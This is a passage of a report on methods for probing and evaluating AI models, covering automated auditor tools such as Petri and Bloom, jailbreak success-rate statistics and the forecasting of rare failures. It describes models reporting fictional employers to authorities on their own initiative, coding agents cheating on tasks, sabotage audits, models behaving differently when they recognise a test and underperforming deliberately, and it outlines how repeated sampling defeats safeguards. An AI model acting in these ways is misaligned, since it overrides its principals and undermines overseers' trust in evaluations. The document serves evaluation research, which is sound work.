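Weidinger and colleagues also describe looking for representation harms in a model's training data. Image models learn from collections of captioned pictures that are too large for anyone to look through, so researchers use software to summarise the collections. Weidinger and colleagues name two such tools. Google's Know Your Data lets users filter a collection of images and see which attributes tend to occur together. REVISE, from Princeton University, looks for imbalances in objects, people and places.

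A program can group images by converting each one into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists, and then putting images with similar lists together. Researchers then name each group after looking at a sample from it, as Anthropic did with its testers' conversations. If most of the training images with "disabled" in the caption fell into a group of wheelchair photographs, that would suggest the model was trained on few other depictions of disabled people.

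A researcher can measure associations in a dataset by counting. Suppose that a collection has 5,000 photographs captioned "Peshawar" and that 2% of all captions in the collection include the word "dusty". If the two words were unrelated, about 100 of the Peshawar captions would include "dusty". If the researcher finds 900, the word appears nine times as often as expected by chance. That would give the people prompting the model something to test. It might also help explain the experience of a Pakistani participant, who told Qadri and colleagues that a prompt for people spending their day in Peshawar had produced a dusty street with a few rickshaws instead of the city's markets and old woodwork.

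Omissions are harder to find this way, because a map of the data shows only what the data contains. A researcher who has never heard of Dalit dance won't notice that there are no pictures of it. The tools also depend on captions. If photographers seldom mention disabilities that aren't visible, the collection may include pictures of people with those disabilities that researchers can't find and that the model can't learn to connect with the word "disabled".

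A model's outputs may differ from the patterns in its training data, for example by exaggerating them. Lichtenberg and colleagues draw on a theory from economics and psychology that people form stereotypes by remembering whatever most distinguishes a group from others, even if most of its members lack it. They suggest that image models do something similar. Suppose a third of the photographs captioned "disabled person" show a wheelchair, compared with one in a thousand of the rest. The wheelchair is then by far the clearest visual sign of the caption, and a model that learns to match images to captions may draw one in much more than a third of its pictures of disabled people.

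The outputs may also be less biased than the data, since developers can adjust a model after its initial training, and a product may rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. However, Weidinger and colleagues cite research showing that filters meant to remove harmful content can disproportionately remove material about some groups. A researcher who examined the collection before filtering might find a group well represented and not realise that the model was trained on much less material about it.

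The reverse inference, from a model's outputs to its training data, is no safer. Several participants in Qadri and colleagues' study blamed the training data for the outsider's view they saw in the images. They may well have been right, but the study didn't examine the data or vary the prompts one word at a time, so it couldn't separate the influence of the data from that of the wording. To check, a researcher would need both the data and the model. People outside the company seldom have access to a commercial model's training data, so for most products in use they can only prompt the model and examine its outputs.

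## Probing by automated agents

Testing by hand is slow because people have to hold and judge every conversation. Developers now often give both jobs to language models. An auditor model converses with the model under test, called the target, and a judge model scores the transcript. People write the auditor's instructions and read the conversations with the most striking scores.

Weidinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that this approach scaled well but had so far produced poorer tests than people did. The tools and the models that run them have changed a lot since then.

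### Half a million questions

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions for a chatbot built on the same model. They gave Gopher only the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, and collected 500,000 different questions. A smaller model, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

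The Frontier Model Forum gives a very different figure in its summary of this work, about 500,000 questions "that elicited offensive responses". The researchers asked roughly that many questions with their simplest method, and about one in 27 led to an offensive reply. Across all their methods, Perez and colleagues claim tens of thousands of offensive replies.

Only 2.3% of these questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of a set written by people paid to provoke a chatbot. The automated questions were therefore closer to small talk, which human red teams tend to neglect. They also exposed different faults. Of the 100 phrases most likely to make a reply offensive, 37 never appeared in the human testers' conversations. The researchers found one of the chatbot's jokes, about dyslexic people, 546 times in the training data.

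Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and the training rewarded the model for repeating that question. The new questions mostly repeated one finding, so the tenfold rise in the percentage overstated how much the probing had improved.

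A milder version of the training produced questions about as varied and provocative as the human ones, so the 2023 verdict was already debatable. However, the main measure of variety was how many words and phrases the questions shared, and two questions with no words in common can still probe the same weakness.

Some of the 500,000 replies also contained text copied from the training data. The researchers searched for runs of 13 words that matched the data and found 1,709 replies with such passages. In 821 of these, the passage occurred only once in the data. Detecting the copying required this second rule because the judge was trained to recognise insults and would pass a copied blog post that contained none.

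The researchers also used a model to suggest groups that the chatbot might treat badly. They gave it 31 groups, such as those protected by American law, and it produced 10,000 more. The chatbot was most offensive about majority groups such as white men, apparently because of the wording of its standing instructions. The suggestions also included gnomes and "people who like brunch", so Perez and colleagues recommend that people review any bias found this way.

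### From a seed to a transcript

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the open-source Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. A researcher begins with a seed instruction, usually a few sentences describing a situation for the auditor to create. In one seed, the auditor plays a patient who believes a doctor is poisoning them. In another, it must use only up and down arrows to communicate while trying to get the target to misbehave.

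The auditor writes the user's messages. If the target is meant to act as an agent, the auditor also invents tools for it and makes up the results of using them. The auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different message, or write the beginning of the target's reply. Early versions of the auditor asked leading questions, gave up after a single refusal or badgered the target until it complied. Anthropic reduced these behaviors by repeatedly reading transcripts and rewriting the auditor's instructions.

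The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user and self-preservation. It has to pick out quotations before it writes a summary, which makes it less likely to invent details.

In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, so each target had 555 conversations and received 2,775 sets of scores. Because there are too many transcripts to read in full, researchers filter them by score and read the most interesting ones.

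The target may do something the seed didn't mention, and the auditor can then pursue it, as a human tester would follow up an odd reply. The arrows leave plenty of room for such surprises. A seed that names the behaviour to look for leaves less room, and Anthropic warns that the auditor may then nudge the target towards that behaviour in unrealistic ways.

People will probably read about an unexpected behaviour only if the judge has a dimension that covers it. A chatbot that recommends a basic computer class to a retired engineer isn't deceiving anyone or trying to preserve itself, so its transcript would probably rank near the bottom. Anthropic included some broad dimensions, such as "needs attention", which can catch oddities that fit nowhere else, much like the comment box on the form for judging images. But the judge still has to detect that something is odd.

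### The whistleblowing experiments

While running its varied seeds, Anthropic noticed that some targets tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. This usually happened when the target had powerful tools, wide access to information and instructions to act on its own. Anthropic doesn't think current models should generally do this, because they see only part of the situation and often misunderstand it.

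The researchers read transcripts from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and identified four factors that might matter. They then placed several models in fictional organisations, gave them a routine task such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid the evidence of wrongdoing among the files. They varied the scenario to test each factor.

| What the researchers varied | What they found |
|---|---|
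| Whether the target acted alone or reported to a user | Targets acting alone were much more likely to blow the whistle. The others usually just told the user. |
| Whether the organisation's leaders were involved | When they weren't, targets preferred to raise the matter internally. |
| Dramatic hints, such as a note that the regulator must not find out | These had a measurable effect on only two models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. |
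| Whether there was any wrongdoing | Targets sometimes reported harmless acts too, such as releasing clean water into the ocean, though less often. |

This experiment is a good example of following up a lead, because the researchers generated new conversations instead of counting the ones that had given them the idea. It also shows how an auditor can spoil a test. In some conversations, the auditor cast the target as an assistant and asked whether any authorities ought to know, which tested whether the target would respond to a hint. Anthropic gave the auditor clearer guidance, but this only partly solved the problem.

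The clean water result is the most informative because it suggests that the models were partly responding to the kind of story they seemed to be in, where a secret memo usually means a crime. A model that behaves alarmingly in a melodramatic scenario may not do so in an ordinary office, so the behavior needs to be tested there too.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can flag transcripts that contain no problem or miss ones that do, and people who read only the flagged transcripts will notice only the first kind of error. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and that the judge flags 80 of these and 5% of the rest. People then have 575 transcripts to read, 495 of them false alarms, which is tedious, but they will find the 80 problems. The other 20 are among the 9,425 transcripts that the judge passed, and someone who reads 100 of those at random has only about a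 one in five chance of finding any.

Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for flagging replies, which misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms. That seems right for exploration, where missing a lead is worse than wasting an hour. A lower threshold doesn't help when the judge shares the target's fault. Weidinger and colleagues warn that models may fail to identify harmful behaviour they exhibit themselves. A judge that treats portion control as good advice for everyone won't flag it in a conversation with someone who has an eating disorder.

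There is also some evidence that judge models favour their own developer's models. Anthropic found that GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did, but agreed more closely with those judges about other developers' models. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, tended to give scores of 1 or 10 and to underrate worrying transcripts, though Anthropic had written the judge's instructions with its own Claude Opus 4.1 in mind.

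When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the correlation between its scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Anthropic points out that some inconsistency is useful in exploratory work, because a judge that always gives a transcript the same score will always overlook the same transcripts. Consistent scores are preferable when the aim is to measure a behaviour.

### Measuring one behaviour

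*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), released two months after Petri, is a companion tool for that purpose. The researcher describes a single behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. One model interprets the description and generates scenarios that might elicit the behaviour. Another runs them on the target, and a judge scores how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

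Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. In this report's terms, Petri does open-ended probing and Bloom does directed evaluation. Bloom leaves out the ability to rewind a conversation, which helps find failures but would make it hard to measure how often they occur. Its scenarios change from run to run, unlike the questions in a fixed benchmark, unless the researcher sets it up to keep them the same.

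To check whether Bloom measures what it should, the researchers gave a Claude model secret instructions to behave oddly in one of ten ways, such as becoming more and more cheerful. Bloom's scores clearly separated the altered model from the normal one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers had assumed they were adding this quirk, but the transcripts showed that the normal model already promoted itself about as much as the altered one. Even a directed test can therefore produce a surprise if someone reads the conversations.

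Bloom's best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked 40 transcripts much as people did, with a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by correcting this model's mistakes. The choice of model to play the user also matters. The cheerful model scored about six points higher than the normal one when other models played the user, but only about one point higher with GPT-5, so a team that used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the quirk hardly existed.

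Bloom also has a setting for variety. At 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four variations on each. The variations could help show whether small changes matter, but the set should count as ten different ideas, not 50.

### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with very little direction, and the conversations drifted into what became known as a "spiritual bliss attractor state", with expressions of gratitude, spiral emojis and descriptions of silence. In *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish discuss this state with an interviewer who compares it to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. It is not an obvious thing to put on a list of risks.

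Once people had noticed the pattern, they could count how often it occurred. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post that cites the model's May 2025 system card, reports the pattern in about 100% of open-ended conversations between two copies of the model.

A pattern that is nearly universal in one setting can evidently be very rare in conversations with users. For the same system card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between people and an earlier version of the model using Clio, a tool that analyses transcripts while protecting users' privacy. The model expressed great happiness in 1,787 of them, or 0.71%. Clio grouped these conversations by cause, and exchanges about consciousness made up 3.87% of them, or about 69 of the original 250,000. This count doesn't measure exactly the same thing as the earlier one.

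Anthropic also used the conversations between copies to set the cutoff for a more structured test. An auditor played 850 simulated users, and Claude could end any conversation. Anthropic counted how many Claude ended before the seventh turn, the average point at which Claude ended conversations with itself. Claude most often ended conversations involving harmful requests, and rarely ended those about programming or legal questions.

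### Searching the transcripts

A single AI agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce, a research organisation that built Docent to analyse such transcripts. Docent summarises, groups and searches transcripts, and Transluce says it also helps users form hypotheses. It can find broken tasks as well as bad behaviour, which helps when an agent fails only because the test was faulty.

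A search in Docent starts with a rubric describing what the user wants to find, and a language model decides which transcripts match it. Like a judge's list of dimensions, the rubric limits the search to what someone thought to look for. Summaries and groups are better suited to finding what nobody asked about, provided the summaries don't leave out unusual details. A notice in Transluce's *Search and clustering* now advises users not to make these functions their main way of working, and to have a coding agent draw up a plan for the analysis instead. A model then also decides what to look for in the transcripts.

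### Models that recognise a test

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Petri's early transcripts contained many clues that they were tests. Some messages carried dates from 2024, before the end of the target's training data. Anthropic also compared the auditor's messages with those of real users. The auditor was supposed to write in lower case with spelling mistakes, but it used "curious" 233 times as often as real users did and "genuine" 183 times as often, and it asked nearly six times as many questions per message.

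Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks the auditor's actions and asks for a rewrite of any that seem implausible. The researchers also edited the seeds, for instance by adding specific names and places, and wrote 70 new ones, for a total of 181. On Claude models, the checker and the edits together reduced signs that the target had recognised the test by a median of 47%. This measure counts only recognition that the target states openly. Anthropic expects unstated recognition to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

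In more realistic scenarios, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some targets had probably just missed the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among more mundane material. A low score can therefore reflect a missed opportunity rather than good behavior.

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by how often Petri's transcripts passed for the real one when paired with transcripts of real use. Indistinguishable transcripts would do so about half the time. In tests of whether coding agents cheat on their tasks, Petri's did so only 4.6% of the time. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised this to 32.8%. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, so the artificial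 setting may not have distorted the results much here.

Other teams have tried to make the scenes more convincing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, built a version of Petri that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* describes preparing the setting in advance so that the auditor doesn't have to make it up each time. In 160 audits that used this approach to test Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage, the model considered sabotage unprompted in one case and did no serious scheming. The audits were also more consistent than ordinary Petri audits.

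Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed the tool to the non-profit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says that the new version includes Bloom and can test a model with its real instructions and surrounding software.

### Are the tests still poorer?

The 2023 judgement now looks too harsh as a general statement. Automated agents can hold long conversations, change course after a refusal and produce many variations on an idea. They can also find failures that occur in ordinary use. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes agents that Transluce trained to write realistic prompts for several open-weight models. The agents were looking for specified behaviours but discovered previously unknown ones, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

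Automated agents are weaker at deciding what to probe. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions, and worked best when a person gave them specific instructions (seeds). Newer models may do better, but in January 2026 Anthropic still said that most of the time it spent on seeds went to brainstorming possible behaviours, often by reading about real incidents and talking to colleagues. Gaps in human testers' knowledge therefore carry over to the seeds they write.

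None of these studies compared how many unexpected problems people and agents found in the same model, so it is hard to say which is better at open-ended probing. They probably work best together. A clinician could write a seed about an ordinary question, such as what to have for breakfast, and an auditor could vary the user's age, history and tone over several hundred conversations. The clinician should then read a random selection, including some that the judge rated harmless, because she might recognise a problem that the judge had no category for. The number of problems found wouldn't give a failure rate for real users.

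## Why open-ended probing cannot test a hypothesis

Suppose a tester spends a day probing a model and logs 100 prompts, seven of which led to replies she considered harmful. Her colleagues may want to know whether the model can fail in this way, how often it does, whether it is worse than a competitor's model, and what triggers the failure. She can answer only the first question from her log. Weidinger and colleagues state that probing doesn't test hypotheses about capabilities, but they don't explain why. The reasons depend on the kind of claim.

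| Claim | What would support it | Does probing supply this? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can behave this way | One recorded reply, with the version and settings | Yes |
| It does so in a certain share of replies | Prompts drawn at random from a stated population, and a definition of failure fixed beforehand | No |
| It does so more often than another model | The same prompts, number of attempts and definition for both, and a grader that is equally accurate on both | No |
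| A certain feature of the prompt causes it | New prompts that differ only in that feature, each sent many times | It suggests which feature to vary |
| The model doesn't behave this way | Enough random prompts to put a low ceiling on the rate, though never at zero | No |
| The model has a certain capability | Repeated success on new tasks whose answers it can't have memorised | It may supply a first success |
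| The model lacks a certain capability | Failure despite the best available prompting, on a test that a capable model passes | No |

### What one reply can show

If a tester has saved a harmful reply from a model, that reply proves the model can produce it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof".

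For some harms, one example is enough to justify a fix. If a chatbot for children has even once explained how to hide an eating disorder from a parent, the company should start fixing it without waiting to measure how often this happens. But the example shows only that the failure can occur in the version and settings the tester used, and it doesn't explain why. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed test item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because the cause may be ambiguous wording, a random error by the model or a fault in the software that reads its answers.

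### Searching is different from counting

Probing is good at finding failures because even a rare one will probably turn up if the tester sends enough prompts. Suppose each prompt independently has a 2% chance of producing a failure. The chance that 100 prompts produce no failures is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the tester has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one.

If the chance per prompt were 10%, she would be almost certain to see a failure. Finding one would therefore barely help her distinguish a 2% problem from a 10% problem. It would not rule out a much rarer problem either. At 0.2% per prompt, she would have an 18% chance of finding a failure with 100 prompts and an 86% chance with 1,000, so whether she finds one depends on how many prompts she tries as well as on the model.

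The share of failures in her log isn't a failure rate either, because she spends more time where she finds failures. Suppose she sends 100 varied prompts and gets two failures. She follows up one of them with 20 close variants, of which ten fail, so 12 of the 120 prompts in her log failed, or 10%. If she had sent 100 variants and the same share had failed, the total would be 52 in 200, or 26%, for the same model. The 41% that the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported for eating-disorder content also depended on the mix of prompts, though those prompts came from a fixed list.

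To estimate a rate, a team first has to define the population of prompts the rate applies to. Someone must be able to sample that population, at least in principle, as they could with questions about food from adult users in Britain. The prompts that testers happen to think of on a given day don't form such a population.

### Comparing two models

Open-ended probing makes it hard to compare models, even when teams report numbers. Testers usually don't send both models the same prompts, because they choose each prompt in response to the model's previous replies. They may also stop testing one model sooner. If two models both fail on 2% of prompts, a tester who sends ten prompts to the first and 60 to the second has an 18% chance of finding a failure in the first and a 70% chance in the second.

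Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in published attack success rates. In the jailbreak studies they examined, the rate was the share of goals that the attackers achieved, such as getting instructions for a phishing website. The researchers running those studies could try each goal several times and count it as achieved if any attempt worked.

One of their cases is a study by Huang and colleagues, who compared two attacks on a version of Meta's Llama 2. Their own method, which varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words, succeeded on 89% of the goals. The rival method, which adds a computer-generated string of characters to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. But Huang and colleagues collected 392 replies per goal for their own method and let a program pick the most promising one, while they collected a single reply per goal for the rival. An attack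 that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two percentages don't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings mattered by collecting 49 replies to each prompt at each of 49 settings. The average chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of prompts with at least one harmful reply among the 49 rose as the settings became more random.

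A simplified case shows how both can be true. Under one setting, 20 out of 100 prompts always fail and the other 80 never do. Under another, each of the 100 prompts fails 20% of the time. With one reply per prompt, the average failure rate is 20% under both settings. With 49 replies per prompt, the share of prompts that fail at least once is still 20% under the first setting but almost 100% under the second, because the chance that a prompt never fails is 0.8⁴⁹, or about 0.00002.

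Repeating a request unchanged can be a powerful attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks against a smaller version of Llama 2. The best succeeded on 88% of goals, most succeeded on less than 60%, and the unaltered requests, tried once each, succeeded on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unaltered requests 50 times each, at a setting that made the replies very random, 83% of them got at least one harmful reply. They used a different grader, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable, but the result makes the cleverness of most of the jailbreaks look less important.

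Equal numbers of attempts don't make the comparison fair if the grader makes different mistakes about the two models. On average,

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of failure, t is the share of real failures that the grader catches and f is the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. In an example from *Comparison requires valid measurement*, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. It nevertheless reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply that for the first system it catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of acceptable replies, while for the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. This happens in practice too. Researchers in another study reported that their graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful one, and rarely made that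 mistake with other models.

The prompts may also be less harmful than their label suggests. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues wrote include one for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it probably hasn't broken any policy, but the answer counts as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities in that set would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy.

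*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often adopt a success criterion from an earlier dataset or grader without stating it. The review also applied eight graders to identical replies. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust. That experiment covered only two models, two attacks and one set of English prompts, so it shows that the ranking can reverse but not how often it does.

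Even with perfect grading, a fair comparison needs many prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates that a team would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Larger differences need fewer prompts, but by the same calculation, a team would still need about 300 per condition to detect a gap like Bard's, where 10 of 20 replies were harmful in one condition and 8 of 20 in the other.

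### Finding the cause

In the invented log about older people, the tester changed the neighbour's age from 74 to 34 and got better advice. Changing one detail was the right idea, but a single pair of replies is weak evidence. If the chatbot recommended a basic computer class in 30% of its replies regardless of age, there would still be a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) that only the older neighbour would get this advice.

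She did repeat one prompt, about the retired engineer, and saw the fault in three of five replies. But she never repeated a matching prompt about a younger engineer. Suppose she had, and all five replies were good. If age made no difference, the three bad replies out of ten would all come from the retired engineer prompt about 8% of the time. The result would have been promising, but most researchers would want more than five replies per prompt.

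To find out whether age is the cause, she would need fresh replies, as Tukey required, and would have to decide how many to collect before seeing any. She might also vary the neighbour's sex or the wording of the request, since the effect could depend on either.

### Finding nothing

A round that finds no failures doesn't show that there are none. People may be tempted to conclude that it does, as doctors may be when an operation has gone well for every patient so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a formula for this case in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication hasn't occurred in n patients, and n is more than about 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

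The "rule of three" follows from the calculation used above for searching. If failures occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 random prompts produce no failures, the true rate could still be about 1%.

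The number of prompts needed rises quickly as failures become rarer. According to Kaur, to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a team needs 299 prompts in a row without a failure. It needs 2,995 for a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, without a failure 59% of the time.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. If a team writes 300 prompts as 25 variations on each of 12 ideas, the replies within each group tend to resemble one another. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within groups, a standard correction that Kaur describes reduces the 300 prompts to the equivalent of about 88, and the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 3.4%. The prompts must also resemble those that the claim is about. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user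 queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A clean result on such prompts doesn't limit how often the model might fail in ordinary use. The result might still be relevant to deliberate attacks, but Kaur's data can't show whether it is, because they cover only ordinary queries.

Adaptive probing breaks the assumption of independence here, as it does for the Good-Turing estimate. Kaur would count an expert's hundred adaptive probes as one trial, because they form a single attempt to find a fault. If that attempt finds no fault, it shows with 95% confidence only that similar attempts would succeed no more than 95% of the time. Ten such attempts by different testers, each starting from scratch and finding no fault, would lower that limit to about 26%. Both limits apply to testers' success rate, not to the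 share of users who receive a harmful reply.

A clean round can still be useful evidence, and one by a skilled tester may be better evidence than a long list of clean prompts. Suppose a team's procedure finds a certain fault in 90% of models whose risk is unacceptable and in 10% of those whose risk is acceptable. If the team doesn't find the fault in a new model, the odds that its risk is unacceptable fall to a ninth of what they were. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark to match this, if the failure rate were 0.1% for unacceptable models and 0.05% for acceptable ones.

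However, these percentages are illustrations, and hardly any team knows its own. To estimate them, a team would have to run the same procedure on models known to have the fault and on others known to be acceptable. That would turn its probing into a directed evaluation, with a defined fault and a repeatable procedure. The acceptable models are needed because a high success rate on faulty ones isn't enough. If the team also wrongly reported the fault in 85% of acceptable models, a round that found nothing would reduce the odds of a fault only to about two-thirds of their previous value.

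### Forecasting rare failures

Developers also need to know about failures too rare to appear in any test they can practically run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the risk of such failures from a sample that contains none. A prompt that produced a harmless reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, and the method uses this chance, called the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sending the prompt many times or, for a specific harmful text, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word.

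Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues write Q(n) for the level that only one prompt in n reaches. They found that, for large n, it tends to follow

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that depend on the model, the behaviour and the kind of prompt. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The value of −ln Q has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 6.1 and then 4.1. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had seen no harmful replies at all could still see trouble coming.

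Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on Claude models from 2024. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They fitted the line to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample, then compared the forecast with the highest probability in a much larger one. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their combinations of sample sizes and models, forecasts for the worst prompt were that close 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution underestimated it 72% of the time.

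A factor of ten is a wide margin, but much better than no estimate. Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact harmful text, so the same information in other words didn't count. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a telltale keyword. They predicted correctly 75% of the time when some prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

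The method doesn't work for an open-ended session, because it assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model, and that users may put it to new uses. They also explain that searching hard for a behaviour is no substitute, because someone can find cases too rare ever to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a search for extreme failures shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable such failures are. Its method, which the researchers tried on 12 models, searches for extreme cases and estimates their probability under a separately chosen set of prompts.

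A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), tested a related forecast on 7,725 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of the prompts to the evaluation, treated the rest as future use, and reported that the forecast was reliable. But the prompts were 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so a random split would have put most requests in both groups, and the "future" prompts weren't very new.

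### Deciding afterwards what counts

Statisticians have long worried about researchers who run many analyses and publish the one that worked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. If the data had come out differently, she might have chosen a different analysis that seemed just as sensible. Her result is one of many she would have accepted.

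Gelman and Loken discuss an experiment by Bem, who claimed in 2011 to have found evidence of extrasensory perception. He asked 100 students to predict where a picture would appear on a screen, and they beat chance with erotic pictures but not with others. Bem replied to critics that he had chosen the hypothesis about erotic pictures in advance, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken have no reason to doubt this, but they point out that other outcomes would also have fitted the theory. If the students had done worse than chance with erotic pictures, for instance, Bem could have said that arousal interfered with their powers. Having a general hypothesis beforehand isn't enough if the researcher is free to decide later which results would confirm it.

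A tester who suspects that a chatbot treats older people differently might count a shorter answer as a sign of this, or simpler words, or a mention of grandchildren. Suppose she would accept any of ten such signs, and each appears in 5% of replies to people of any age. If the signs are independent, about 40% of replies will contain at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). She can therefore honestly report many signs even if the chatbot doesn't take age into account.

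In *HARKing* (1998), Kerr named a related practice, "hypothesizing after the results are known", which means presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though it had come first. Kerr gave survey evidence that researchers widely practise at least some forms of it and widely regard them as inappropriate. In *The Costs of HARKing* (2022), Rubin challenges the twelve possible harms that Kerr listed. Open-ended probing is supposed to produce hypotheses after the results, so testers can easily avoid HARKing by saying in the log that theirs came from the results.

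Gelman and Loken also think it completely reasonable for scientists to refine a hypothesis in light of the data, and they note that forking paths matter less when effects are large and measurements precise. If a chatbot insults the user in 48 out of 50 repetitions of a prompt, the tester's flexibility can't explain the result. But those repetitions measure the failure rate only for that prompt, which she chose because it had already failed.

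### Capabilities

Probing is a particularly poor guide to what a model can't do. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, points out that a model that leaves something out of a reply produces the same text as one that is unable to include it. To separate the two, the researchers showed models a reply that met a criterion their own reply had failed. In one condition, the model chose which reply was better to send without being told the criterion. In the other, it was told the criterion and had to pick the reply that met it. For criteria that accounted for 85% of the lost marks, the models picked the reply that met the criterion only when told what the criterion was. For only 4%, they couldn't identify that reply even when told.

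Most of the failures therefore didn't come from an inability to recognise a good reply. But recognising a good reply is easier than writing one. When the researchers gave the models their own explanation of what had been missing, the new replies met the criterion only 53% of the time.

*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a simpler example. It concerns supernatural solutions to problems, and others that don't rely on ordinary causes. Three models produced such solutions in 80% to 87% of cases when the researchers explicitly asked for them, so the models were able to write them even though they didn't under ordinary prompts. A tester who never asked for them might well have concluded that the models couldn't.

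Besides changing the prompt, evaluators can help a model show what it can do by giving it extra tools, more attempts or further training. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how researchers drew the capability out is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that, on certain agent tasks, such differences in method mattered much more than differences between model versions. Models may also underperform deliberately when they detect a test. To claim that a model lacks a capability, evaluators therefore need to make a serious effort to draw it out, and to show that the same effort succeeds with a model known to have it. Even then, someone may later find a method that draws the capability out.

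A success can mislead too. If a tester asks ten multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that guesses every time has a 94% chance of getting at least one right. A model that solves the riddle about the coffee bean may have worked out the answer or memorised it. Weidinger and colleagues warn that established tests can lose their validity when models have seen the answers in their training data. A new riddle of the same kind would be more informative, and 20 would be more informative still.

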